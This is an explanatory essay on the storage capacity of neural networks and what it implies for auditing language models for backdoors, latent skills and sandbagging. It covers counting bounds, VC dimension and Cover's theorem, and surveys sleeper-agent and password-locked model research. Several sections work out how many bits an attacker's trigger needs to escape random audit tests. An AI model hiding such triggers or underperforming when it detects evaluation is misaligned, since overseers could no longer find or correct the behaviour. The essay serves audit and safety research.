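# How many hidden behaviours a neural network can hold, and what an audit would need to find them

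## Hidden behaviours, model size and audits: what has to be counted

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, which its developer sets by training the network on examples rather than by hand. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, have billions of these numbers. Nobody can yet work out a model's full behaviour by reading them, so developers and outside auditors learn what a model does mostly by testing it. A hidden behaviour is something a model does only under conditions that ordinary testing does not meet.

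A model is stored as a finite list of numbers, each with finite precision, so it can hold only a finite amount of information and therefore only a limited number of unrelated hidden behaviours. We can estimate that limit, and judge whether knowing it would help anyone who has to search the model, using fairly simple arithmetic and results on the storage limits of artificial neurons that go back to the 1960s.

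### Parameters, bits and tokens

A model's parameters are the numbers set during training. Most of them are weights, which determine how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The difference between parameters and weights does not matter for counting.

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Picking one option out of four takes two bits, one out of 1,024 takes ten, and one out of N takes log₂ N. Weight precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. A 16-bit weight can take at most 2^16 = 65,536 values, and an 8-bit weight at most 256. Both precisions are in common use. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Ministral 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in a 16-bit format. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) starts from the official release of the larger Qwen3.8-27B, which has 8-bit weights.

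Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which might break into "un", "believe" and "able". A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can use. Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary has 248,077 entries.

During training, an algorithm has the model predict the next token in many texts and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In fine-tuning, a developer continues training a working model on a smaller set of additional data to adapt it to a task or change its manner. Fine-tuning takes little computation compared with the original training, and anyone who has the weights can do it. It is a convenient way to plant a hidden behaviour and also one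 of the ways an auditor can reveal one.

### Backdoors, latent skills and conditional policies

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately planted and tied to a trigger, which is an input, or a feature of an input, that switches the behaviour on. The trigger can be a meaningless string of tokens that no ordinary user would type, but it can also be innocuous. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) summarises experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to behave helpfully until the context indicated deployment, and then to behave harmfully. One such indication was the current year in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

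A latent skill is an ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. For example, a chat model might play chess badly when a user asks for a move in plain English, but play well when the prompt is laid out like a tournament record. The skill is in the weights in both cases, but the plain-English request does not elicit it, which can happen without anyone intending it.

A conditional policy is behaviour that a model shows only when the context has certain features. In sandbagging, for example, a model performs below its real ability when the context looks like an evaluation, and normally otherwise. This condition is much looser than a fixed string, because very many different prompts look like evaluations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that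 dangerous capabilities could therefore escape notice before release.

These categories are not sharply separated. A switch that depends on the year is a backdoor if someone planted it and a conditional policy if it arose by accident in training. For the arithmetic, a switch's origin matters less than how precisely one has to specify its condition and the behaviour it triggers. Auditors can practise on models with known hidden behaviours, including the 56 released with *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

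### A model to calculate with

The running example for these estimates is a language model with 8 billion parameters, each stored at 16 bits. This is a common size. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of openly available language models, lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first among models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 152.4 million downloads.

The model has a vocabulary of 2^17 = 131,072 tokens, roughly half that of Qwen3.8-27B. Its possible backdoors have triggers of exactly three tokens, in order. There are 2^17 choices for each position, so the number of possible triggers is

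2^17 × 2^17 × 2^17 = 2^51 ≈ 2.25 × 10^15,

or a little over two quadrillion. When a trigger appears, the model gives one of 1,024 (2^10) possible responses. One can think of these as a fixed catalogue of things an attacker might want: a particular sentence, a particular flaw in a piece of code, a refusal, and so on.

The three-token example is close to the easiest interesting case for an auditor. A fourth token would multiply the number of triggers by another 131,072, and a trigger such as "the prompt implies that it is next year" is not a string of fixed length.

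### What an audit can establish

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe AI audits as structured evaluations that aim to identify risks and improve transparency, and sort them by the auditor's level of access. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also read the model's weights and internal activity and, under the paper's definition, fine-tune the model. Grey-box access lies between the two; an auditor might, for instance, see the probability the model gives to each possible next token. The paper classes access to training data, documentation and source code separately, as "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, though typically not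 the training data. It argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited.

Either sort of audit can end without finding a hidden behaviour, but showing that none exists takes quite different evidence. An auditor can prove that a backdoor is present by finding one trigger, but trying a million inputs without success proves only that those inputs were not triggers. In the running example, a million three-token strings would cover about one in two billion of the possibilities. Casper and colleagues point out that an AI system has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it completely through queries alone, so auditors rely on rules of thumb about which inputs to try. Someone who hides a backdoor will naturally choose a trigger that those rules of thumb miss.

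The backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues planted in models could survive standard safety training, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field. They could even survive adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly, so they appeared well behaved under evaluation but kept the backdoor.

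An exhaustive audit would establish that no hidden behaviour of a stated kind remains, which is a stronger result than finding none. The kind has to be stated to make the claim definite. For example, "No three-token string makes this model give any of these 1,024 responses" covers a finite list, so one can ask how much work it would take to check. No one knows how to turn "This model has no hidden behaviour whatever" into such a list.

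### Counting what the weights can hold

Take a network with P parameters of b bits each, and hold everything else fixed, including the layout of the network and the code that runs it. Each parameter has at most 2^b possible values. The whole set of parameters therefore has at most

2^b × 2^b × … × 2^b (P times) = 2^(Pb)

possible settings. A setting of the parameters fixes what the network computes, so the network can compute at most 2^(Pb) different functions. (For a language model, the function takes a text to a probability for each possible next token. The randomness in its answers comes from sampling afterwards and adds nothing to the count.)

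Now suppose someone wants to store an arbitrary message of n bits in the weights, in such a way that the network's behaviour reveals which message it was. There are 2^n possible messages, and each needs a function of its own, because two messages with the same function would be indistinguishable. So 2^n cannot exceed 2^(Pb), and n cannot exceed Pb. For the running example,

Pb = 8 × 10^9 × 16 = 1.28 × 10^11 bits,

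which is simply the size of the file that holds the weights, 16 gigabytes.

*Neuronal Capacity* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2018) uses this reasoning to define the capacity of a class of networks as the base-two logarithm of the number of functions the class can implement. This is the number of bits one can store by choosing one of those functions. Dividing capacity by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter, which is more convenient for comparing models of different sizes. The counting argument shows that bits per parameter can never exceed b.

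The argument assumes almost nothing about the network or how it was trained, so it applies very widely but gives only a rough limit. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) use the same count with 64-bit numbers in their standard textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning*, and note as a weakness that the answer depends on how the machine represents numbers. For example, Qwen3.8-27B circulates in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, which people use as versions of one model, but the ceiling is about 4.3 × 10^11 bits for the 16-bit format and 2.2 × 10^11 for the 8-bit one.

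The true capacity may be well below the ceiling. Different settings of the weights often compute the same function. For example, reordering the units inside a layer, together with their connections, changes nothing. This redundancy is small, since the 1,000! orderings of a 1,000-unit layer account for only about 8,500 of the 16 million bits in a million 16-bit weights feeding that layer. Limits on what training can achieve seem to cause the larger loss. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-family models.

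The ceiling applies to arbitrary information, meaning information that no rule shorter than the information itself would reproduce, such as a list of coin tosses. A model can answer more addition problems than it has bits, because one procedure covers them all. Similarly, the single instruction "insert a flaw whenever the first of the three tokens is a number" would create an enormous number of working triggers but take very little storage. The ceiling therefore limits the number of unrelated hidden behaviours, each with its own trigger and response.

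To use the ceiling, an auditor must first work out how many bits one such behaviour takes up, then find the network's capacity, preferably as a figure tighter than Pb. Dividing the capacity by the bits per behaviour gives the largest number of unrelated behaviours that could be present. It doesn't show how many are present or what triggers them, since a model with room for billions of backdoors may have one or none, and a single backdoor can have any of the 2^51 triggers. The work needed to find every hidden behaviour therefore has to be calculated separately, and it depends heavily on whether the auditor can only prompt the model or also has its weights and training records.

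### VC dimension

Much of the theory on the capacity of networks uses the VC dimension, a measure named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis that doesn't require counting weight settings. It applies to classes of functions that answer yes or no. A set of m inputs can be labelled yes or no in 2^m ways. If the class has a function that produces each of these labellings, it "shatters" the set. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

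Straight lines in a plane are a simple example. Each line defines a yes-or-no function that labels points on one side yes and points on the other no, and we may choose which side is which. Three points that do not lie on one line can be labelled in eight ways. A line can produce all eight, because it can separate any one point from the other two or leave all three on the same side. So the VC dimension of these functions is at least 3.

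No set of four points can be split by a line in every possible yes/no labelling. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line can separate that point from the three corners, because any side of a line that contains all three corners contains the whole triangle. Otherwise, the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. No line can then separate the two ends of one diagonal from the two ends of the other, because the crossing point would have to be on both sides of the line. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore exactly 3.

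The second case is the XOR problem ("one or the other but not both"). *On the capacity of neural networks* (Cruciani, 2022) gives the algebra for a single artificial neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 1 or −1. The neuron outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − θ is positive and "no" when it is negative, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights and θ is a threshold. XOR requires "no" for both pairs of equal inputs, and adding those two inequalities gives θ > 0. It requires "yes" for both pairs of unequal inputs, and adding those two gives θ < 0, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

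If a class of networks shatters some set of m prompts, then for any selection of those prompts there are weights that make the network show a hidden behaviour on exactly that selection. Its responses to the m prompts can therefore encode any m bits. However, a VC dimension of m requires only that one such set exist, and that set may be contrived, so a large VC dimension does not mean that the same is possible for every set of m prompts.

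Shattering m inputs takes at least 2^m different functions, so the VC dimension cannot exceed the base-two logarithm of the number of functions in the class. For yes-or-no questions in the running example, that again means at most 1.28 × 10^11. The VC dimension can also be far smaller than this logarithm. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of cut-off rules on the whole numbers from 1 to k, each of which outputs yes below some point and no from there on. There are k such rules, but the VC dimension is 1 however large k is, because no rule outputs no for a smaller number and yes for a larger one. They also describe a class with a single parameter θ, which outputs yes or no according to the sign of sin(θx) and has infinite VC dimension. This depends on unlimited precision, because a real number has infinitely many digits and the sine function can extract any number of them. If θ is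 stored in 16 bits, the VC dimension is at most 16.

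## Working out how many bits one hidden behaviour takes

The number of bits a hidden behaviour takes depends greatly on whether it follows a rule or is arbitrary, in which case the model has to store it individually, like a telephone number.

### Why the number of behaviours has no fixed limit

In the running example each token is one of 2^17, so we can write a three-token string as 51 binary digits. Suppose an attacker picks some of the 51 positions and makes the model misbehave whenever an odd number of the chosen digits are 1. Half of all strings satisfy this parity rule, which gives 2^50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 triggers. Recording which positions the attacker picked takes only 51 bits.

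The network also has to compute the parity. Language models do not receive tokens as binary numbers, so at worst the weights would have to record whether each token in the vocabulary contributes an odd or even number of 1s at each of the three places in the string. That takes 3 × 131,072 = 393,216 bits, about three millionths of the 1.28 × 10^11 bits in the model's file.

A rule can also vary the response. A hash function turns an input into a short string of bits that looks random but is always the same for the same input. With a secret key and a ten-bit output, it would assign one of the 1,024 responses to each of the 2^51 strings without any visible pattern. Storing this rule takes 128 bits for the key, plus the instructions for computing the hash, which stay the same size however many strings there are. A table of the same assignments would take 2^51 × 10 ≈ 2.25 × 10^16 bits, about 176,000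 times the size of the model.

Capacity therefore limits the information in a model's hidden behaviours, not their number. It sets a maximum number of backdoors only if the backdoors are arbitrary. An auditor cannot always tell whether the backdoors they have found are arbitrary. A thousand triggers with no apparent pattern might come from a table with a thousand entries or from a hash with an unknown key, and there is no general method for finding the shortest description of a list.

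### The price of a table

For arbitrary behaviours, we can count the possible tables. Let there be M possible triggers, of which the attacker uses K, and let each trigger have one of 2^r responses. There are C(M, K) ways to choose K triggers out of M, where C(M, K) = M!/(K!(M − K)!). For each choice there are (2^r)^K ways to assign the responses. Every possible table needs its own setting of the weights, so the price is

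log₂ C(M, K) + Kr bits.

When K is much smaller than M, C(M, K) is close to M^K/K!, and for large K Stirling's approximation puts K! near (K/e)^K. Taking logarithms gives a more convenient form,

K × (log₂(M/K) + 1.44 + r) bits,

where 1.44 is log₂ e.

For a single backdoor in the running example, the exact formula gives 51 + 10 = 61 bits, which is less than eight bytes. The convenient form gives 62.4, because Stirling's approximation is poor at K = 1. For a million backdoors, log₂(M/K) is 51 − 19.93 = 31.07, so each one takes 31.07 + 1.44 + 10 = 42.5 bits. Together they take 42.5 million bits, or 5.3 megabytes of a 16-gigabyte file.

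The number of bits per backdoor falls because the order of the table doesn't affect what the model does. Writing out a million trigger-response pairs at 61 bits each would also record their order. There are K! possible orders, and for K = 1 million, log₂ K! is 18.5 million bits, which is the difference between the two totals.

Both formulas assume that the 1,024 responses are already available. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) counts the bits in tables of facts about invented people in the same way, but adds a term for the shared list of possible values, which a model needs to store only once. If each response is an arbitrary string of 20 tokens, one response takes 20 × 17 = 340 bits and all of them take 1,024 × 340 = 348,160 bits. Spread over a million backdoors, this adds about a third of a bit to each. An attacker with just one backdoor would store only that backdoor's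 response, for a total of 51 + 340 = 391 bits. Natural sentences take fewer bits than arbitrary tokens, because a model that already predicts text well needs only log₂(1/p) bits to specify a sentence it gives probability p.

### Triggers that may misfire

An attacker may not mind if a few other inputs set off the backdoor by accident. The misfire rate, ε, is the share of ordinary inputs that do so. Computer scientists have worked out how much memory this tolerance saves in a problem called approximate membership, where a database records a set of items and may occasionally report that an item is in the set when it isn't. The same question arises for backdoors.

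The best-known solution is the Bloom filter, an array of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the program uses several hash functions to pick positions in the array and sets the bits there to 1. To test an item, it checks whether all of that item's bits are 1. Stored items always pass, and other items pass by coincidence with some probability ε. Any such scheme needs at least about log₂(1/ε) bits per item, as Carter and colleagues proved in 1978 (cited in Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008, *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership*). A Bloom filter needs 1.44 times as many, and Dietzfelbinger and Pagh describe schemes that come arbitrarily close to the minimum.

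The proof again works by counting. At misfire rate ε, one setting of the memory accepts about εM inputs, so it can store any set of K triggers among them. Covering all C(M, K) possible sets takes at least C(M, K)/C(εM, K) settings, which is about (1/ε)^K. The memory therefore needs at least about K log₂(1/ε) bits. M cancels out, so the number of bits depends on the allowed misfire rate and not on the number of possible triggers.

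The responses still take r bits each. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh show that a scheme can return the right r-bit value for every stored item with almost no overhead, if it can return anything for other items. So at a misfire rate of one in a million, a backdoor takes about 20 + 10 = 30 bits, compared with 61 for a single exact one.

An attacker can save many bits per trigger only by accepting many false triggers. A false-trigger rate of one in a million across the 2^51 strings produces more than two billion false triggers. *ChainedFilter* (2023) gives a single formula for exact and approximate storage. By that formula, an attacker with a million triggers who accepted one false trigger for every real one would save only two bits per trigger.

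The attacker could also let some triggers fail. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, extend the minimum to this case. If a share δ of the triggers may fail, the price per trigger becomes

(1 − δ) log₂((1 − δ)/ε) + δ log₂(δ/(1 − ε)) bits.

At a misfire rate of one in a million, one hidden behaviour takes 19.9 bits if every trigger must work, 17.5 if one in ten may fail, and 9.0 if half may fail.

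Neural networks seem to come fairly close to these minimums. Guo and Li trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to tell 15,145 random 15-letter strings from all other such strings. Judging by their confidence scores, the networks had stored about 12% more information than the minimum for their error rates. The excess was 14–22% in a 2-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on 10,000 identity numbers or book numbers. The small networks also gave some wrong strings the same high confidence as the right ones. The theory predicts this for a network that uses limited memory as efficiently as possible. A model with many backdoors might likewise respond to inputs that nobody chose as triggers.

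The minimum applies to triggers that resemble the inputs where misfires matter. An attacker who cares only about misfires on ordinary text can use fewer bits by choosing a trigger that rarely occurs there. For example, specifying "misbehave if the prompt contains this token" takes 17 bits. If the token appears in one in a billion ordinary prompts, the behaviour misfires at that same rate, for which the formula would require 30 bits.

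For triggers without that advantage, we can calculate how many bits the attacker needs to survive random tests. Suppose an auditor tries n inputs drawn at random from the possible triggers. The probability that none of them sets off the backdoor is (1 − ε)^n, or about e^(−nε). This is 37% when ε = 1/n and 99% when ε is a hundred times smaller. The attacker therefore needs about log₂ n bits per trigger for a 37% chance of escaping detection, and another 6.6 bits for a 99% chance. At 37%, a million tests require 20 bits per trigger and a billion require 30, so the auditor has to double the number of tests to make the attacker use one more bit per trigger. The number of bits needed stops rising when it reaches that of an exact trigger, which is 51 bits for a single trigger and 32.5 bits each for a million. Exact triggers never misfire, so random tests can detect them only by hitting a real one.

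### Behaviours built from parts the model already has

Auditors worry more about elaborate behaviour, such as writing code with subtle flaws, than about fixed replies. If the model can already write such code, a backdoor needs only a trigger and a pointer, meaning enough information to identify one of the model's abilities. Picking one of 1,024 abilities takes ten bits however complicated the ability is, the same as picking one of 1,024 replies.

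There is some direct evidence that backdoors reuse existing parts in this way. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. During the original training, Gaperon's developers had planted harmless backdoors that make the models switch from English to French or German when given certain sequences of three Latin words.

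Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry this effect. A model has hundreds of these components, which move information between positions in the text. They gave each model English passages followed by a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. They then looked for the heads that normally encode a text's language by comparing French or German passages with English ones, without any trigger.

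In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists of the ten most influential heads from each search shared five heads for French and six for German. Across all three model sizes, the Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists) was between 0.18 and 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. Information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. These results suggest a small detector for the Latin words, connected to components that the model uses for French and German anyway.

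The overlap is only partial, though, and counting shared heads doesn't measure bits. Disabling the shared heads had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large amount of French in the training data. Switching language is also an especially easy case, because any multilingual model needs that ability for ordinary use. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

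Fine-tuning experiments give an upper limit, in bits, on the size of the change that brings out a skill, because that change cannot contain more information than the trained parameters can hold. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues hid skills in models by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, a 7-billion-parameter coding model imitated the poor answers of a much weaker one. Fine-tuning on a few good answers recovered most of its coding ability, so the password training had hidden the skill without removing it.

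Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, asked how few parameters one needs to train to bring out a skill the model already has. They trained only a randomly chosen set of parameters and compared the results with fine-tuning the whole model. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one, and closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. This relationship held across tasks, model families and model sizes. At 16 bits per parameter, 10 to 100 parameters hold 160 to 1,600 bits, and 10,000 hold 160,000.

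In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 13-parameter (208-bit) adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The adapter raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, reached only 83% with the same number of parameters.

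In a second set of runs, training just 13 parameters raised the same model's average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. The model scored 88% on GSM8K before training in those runs, so part of the jump from 76% may reflect the format of prompts and answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and the experiments covered only mathematics. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* suggests that the knowledge was already in the model and that training only had to change its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

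These adapters and selected parameters change what the model does on every input. A backdoor that brought out the skill only on some inputs would also need bits to specify its trigger.

### Skills the model does not have

The number of bits a new skill takes depends on how much of it follows from what the model has already learned, and in some cases we can calculate it. Suppose an attacker wants a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens to read and write a secret code in which every token stands for another one, chosen at random. There are 131,072! such codes, so storing one takes log₂(131,072!) ≈ 2.04 million bits, or 255 kilobytes. If the code instead shifted every token number by the same amount, storing the shift would take 17 bits, and the instructions for applying it would take some more.

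Most skills have no such neat definition, but we can estimate how much information a model takes in as it learns them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes going through the training examples in order. For each one, we record how many bits the model needs to encode the correct answer, which is log₂(1/p) if it gives that answer probability p, and then train the model on the example. The excess description length is the total number of bits recorded minus the number the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. For example, if a model starts at 3 bits per answer and improves steadily to 1 bit over 10,000 examples, it averages 2 bits during training, and the excess is 10,000 × (2 − 1) = 10,000 bits.

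*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this approach with a theorem about a variant of the measure that subtracts the bits the finished model needs for the training examples. The theorem shows that the remainder can serve as an upper limit on the number of bits needed to describe the trained parameters to someone who already knows the training method and the inputs.

*Bits That Count* (2026) used excess description length to compare bringing out existing skills with teaching new ones. Teaching a new skill took orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance, whereas a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out much of an existing skill. Donoway and colleagues explain that if a model has 1,024 equally plausible ways to approach a task, an example that fits only one of them provides the ten bits needed to choose it. *Uncovering Hidden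 Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar contrast as an auditing method.

Excess description length would not include the information in a table of arbitrary backdoors, because it counts only information that helps with new examples. Donoway and colleagues show that its expected value is zero for a model trained on random labels, even if the model has memorised every label. To work out how many bits arbitrary triggers take, one still has to count the possible tables.

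### Prices in the running example

The bit counts below are for one backdoor with an exact three-token trigger, except where the first column gives a different condition. The pointer row assumes that the model already has an internal switch for each skill. If it has none, the rows for trained parameters give a better estimate.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger + behaviour | Price in bits |
|---|---|---|
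| Fixed reply from the catalogue | 51 + 10 | 61 |
| Fixed reply, one of a million backdoors | 32.5 + 10 | 42.5 |
| Fixed reply, misfire rate of one in a million | 20 + 10 | 30 |
| Pointer to one of 1,024 existing skills | 51 + 10 | 61 |
| Existing skill that 13 trained parameters bring out | 51 + 208 | at most 259 |
| Existing skill that 10,000 trained parameters bring out | 51 + 160,000 | at most about 160,000 |
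| New skill: a random code for every token | 51 + 2.04 million | about 2.04 million |

It is easy to count the same information twice when adding up these figures. The figure for a trigger that may misfire replaces the figure for an exact trigger, so adding 20 bits to 51 would count the trigger twice. If a thousand triggers all switch on the secret code, the model stores the code only once, so the total is about 2.1 million bits, not two billion.

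Structure that many behaviours share can be harder to notice. The invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's data have six attributes, including an employer and a working city, but the city is always where the employer has its headquarters. One table of the 263 employers and their cities therefore covers everyone, and counting the city separately for each person would make the total too high. Similarly, suppose the first token of each trigger determines the response. Storing a million responses separately would take 10 million bits, but a table with one response for each possible first token takes only 1.3 million.

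The largest errors come from counting the bits in a table of every triggering prompt when the model could store a rule instead. If a backdoor switches on when the system prompt gives a particular year, more prompts will trigger it than anyone could list, and a table of them would not fit in any model. The rule takes about seven bits to pick one year out of a hundred, plus a connection to whatever the model already uses to represent dates. An auditor who counted the bits in the table would wrongly conclude that the model had no room for the backdoor.

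## Counting the functions that threshold units and networks can compute

To work out the maximum number of behaviours a network can hold, we need to know its total capacity as well as how much each behaviour uses. The size of the weight file gives only a rough upper limit on that capacity. For a single artificial neuron, mathematicians can count exactly how many functions it can compute, and storing the weights more precisely can't raise that number.

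### Dichotomies of a set of points

A perceptron, or threshold unit, is a neuron like the one in the XOR problem, but with any number N of inputs. It outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and "no" if it is negative. A threshold other than zero works like one more weight, on an extra input that is always 1. Each set of N input values is a point in N-dimensional space, and the weights define a flat boundary through the origin, called a hyperplane, that separates the yes points from the no points. The hyperplane is a line when N = 2 and a plane when N = 3.

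A dichotomy of P points is one of the 2^P ways of labelling them yes or no. The unit can produce those that some hyperplane through the origin separates. Call their number C(P, N). (P here is the number of points, not of parameters, and C(P, N) is not a binomial coefficient.)

C(P, N) does not depend on where the points lie, as long as they are in general position, which means that any N of them are linearly independent. For N = 3, this means that no three points lie in a plane with the origin. Points scattered at random meet the condition with probability 1.

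Each point divides the space of possible weights into two halves, one for each label the point can receive, so the number of dichotomies of P points is the number of regions into which P hyperplanes cut that space. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit Steiner with the count in two and three dimensions in 1826 and Schläfli with the general count later in the century. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave a new proof and used the count to work out how much a threshold unit can store.

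### Adding one point at a time

Suppose a unit with N weights can produce C(P, N) dichotomies of P points, and we add one more point. Each dichotomy extends to the new point in at least one way, since the point must fall on one side or the other of a separating hyperplane.

A labelling of the old points extends to the new point in both ways exactly when some hyperplane that produces that labelling passes through the new point. If one does, we can tilt it very slightly to put the new point on either side without changing the old labels. Conversely, suppose two sets of weights agree on all the old points but disagree on the new one. Moving gradually from one set to the other keeps all the old labels, and at some moment the hyperplane must cross the new point.

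To count these cases, note that a hyperplane through the new point has one degree of freedom fewer. Its weights lie in a space of N − 1 dimensions, and only the projections of the old points onto that space affect the labels. The projections are again in general position, so there are C(P, N − 1) such dichotomies. Counting them twice and the rest once gives

C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1).

A single point can have either label, and a unit with a single weight can only change that weight's sign, so C(1, N) and C(P, 1) are both 2. The recursion gives everything else:

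| Points | 1 weight | 2 weights | 3 weights | All labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 64 |

For example, three weights and four points give 8 + 6 = 14 labellings. A neuron with two inputs has three weights if its threshold is counted as one, so it can produce 14 of the 16 labellings of the four points in the XOR problem. It cannot produce XOR or its opposite.

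Pascal's triangle grows by the same addition rule, which leads to Cover's formula:

C(P, N) = 2 × [binom(P − 1, 0) + binom(P − 1, 1) + … + binom(P − 1, N − 1)],

where binom(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. For N = 3 and P = 6 this is 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32, exactly half of the 64 labellings. As long as P is no larger than N, the formula gives 2^P, so the unit can produce every labelling. At N + 1 points it begins to miss some, which makes its VC dimension N.

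### Two bits per weight

Dividing the formula by 2^P gives the share of labellings that the unit can produce. This share equals the probability of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. At P = 2N there are 2N − 1 tosses, so fewer than N heads is exactly as likely as N or more, and the share is one half for every N.

For a large unit, the share falls steeply around that point. When N = 1,000 and there are 1,800 points, we expect about 900 heads, with a standard deviation of about 21. Fewer than 1,000 heads is therefore almost certain, and the unit can produce all but about one in 800,000 labellings. With 2,200 points, it can produce only about one in 100,000. Both figures come from a normal approximation to the formula, derived in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014).

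The fall from 84% to 16% happens between about 1,955 and 2,045 points. The width of this range grows only as the square root of N. For a unit with a million weights, the range is centred on two million points, and its width is about 0.14% of that number.

The load, α, is the number of random patterns divided by the number of weights. Above the critical load, storing all the patterns almost surely becomes impossible. The critical load is therefore 2 for a large threshold unit, and Gardner's later calculation with methods from statistical physics gives the same value. Cover also considered adding patterns with random labels one at a time until no weights fit them all. On average, exactly 2N patterns fit, which confirmed a conjecture based on experiments. Each label is one bit, so the unit stores about 2 bits per weight.

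The count also applies to curved boundaries. If a fixed procedure turns each input into N measurements and the unit then weighs those, only the number of adjustable weights matters. For instance, someone could freeze a language model and train a single yes-or-no unit on 4,096 of its internal values. That unit could store arbitrary labels for about 8,192 inputs if the internal values are in general position.

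### Every threshold function of n binary inputs

We can also count the different functions a unit can compute over all possible combinations of inputs. Suppose the unit has n inputs, each either 1 or −1, with n weights and a threshold. There are 2^n combinations of inputs, which are the corners of an n-dimensional cube.

For n = 3, Cover's formula with eight points and four weights gives 128 functions, but the true number is 104. The corners of a cube are not in general position, because the four corners of each face lie in one plane. Such coincidences can only lower the count, so the formula gives an upper limit. For large n, its last term, about 2^(n²)/n!, dominates, so the capacity can't be much more than n² bits.

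Proving that the capacity really comes close to this limit took decades. The first lower bounds, from the 1960s, guaranteed only about a third and then half of n² bits. Zuev established n² as the correct leading term, and Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi narrowed the remaining uncertainty to a multiple of n. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, settled the matter by proving that the capacity is

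n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits,

with an error that vanishes quickly as n grows. For n = 1,000 that is about 991,500 bits, or 990 for each of the unit's 1,001 parameters.

### Why one count gives 2 bits per weight and the other n

The figure of 2 refers to answers that an attacker can choose freely. On 2,000 random points, a unit with 1,000 weights can produce half of all labellings, or 1,999 bits' worth. On a million random points it can produce many more, about 11,400 bits' worth, but choosing every label freely would take a million bits, so the unit can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings. Using all the corners of the cube as the points raises the number of functions again, but the number of answers that the attacker can set independently stays about the same.

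Baldi and Vershynin interpret the n² bits as n examples of n bits each. Roughly, one can specify a threshold function by naming the n yes inputs closest to its boundary, and naming each one takes n bits. An attacker could encode a message of nearly n² bits in the choice of these inputs, but would have to accept whatever answers the function gives on all other inputs.

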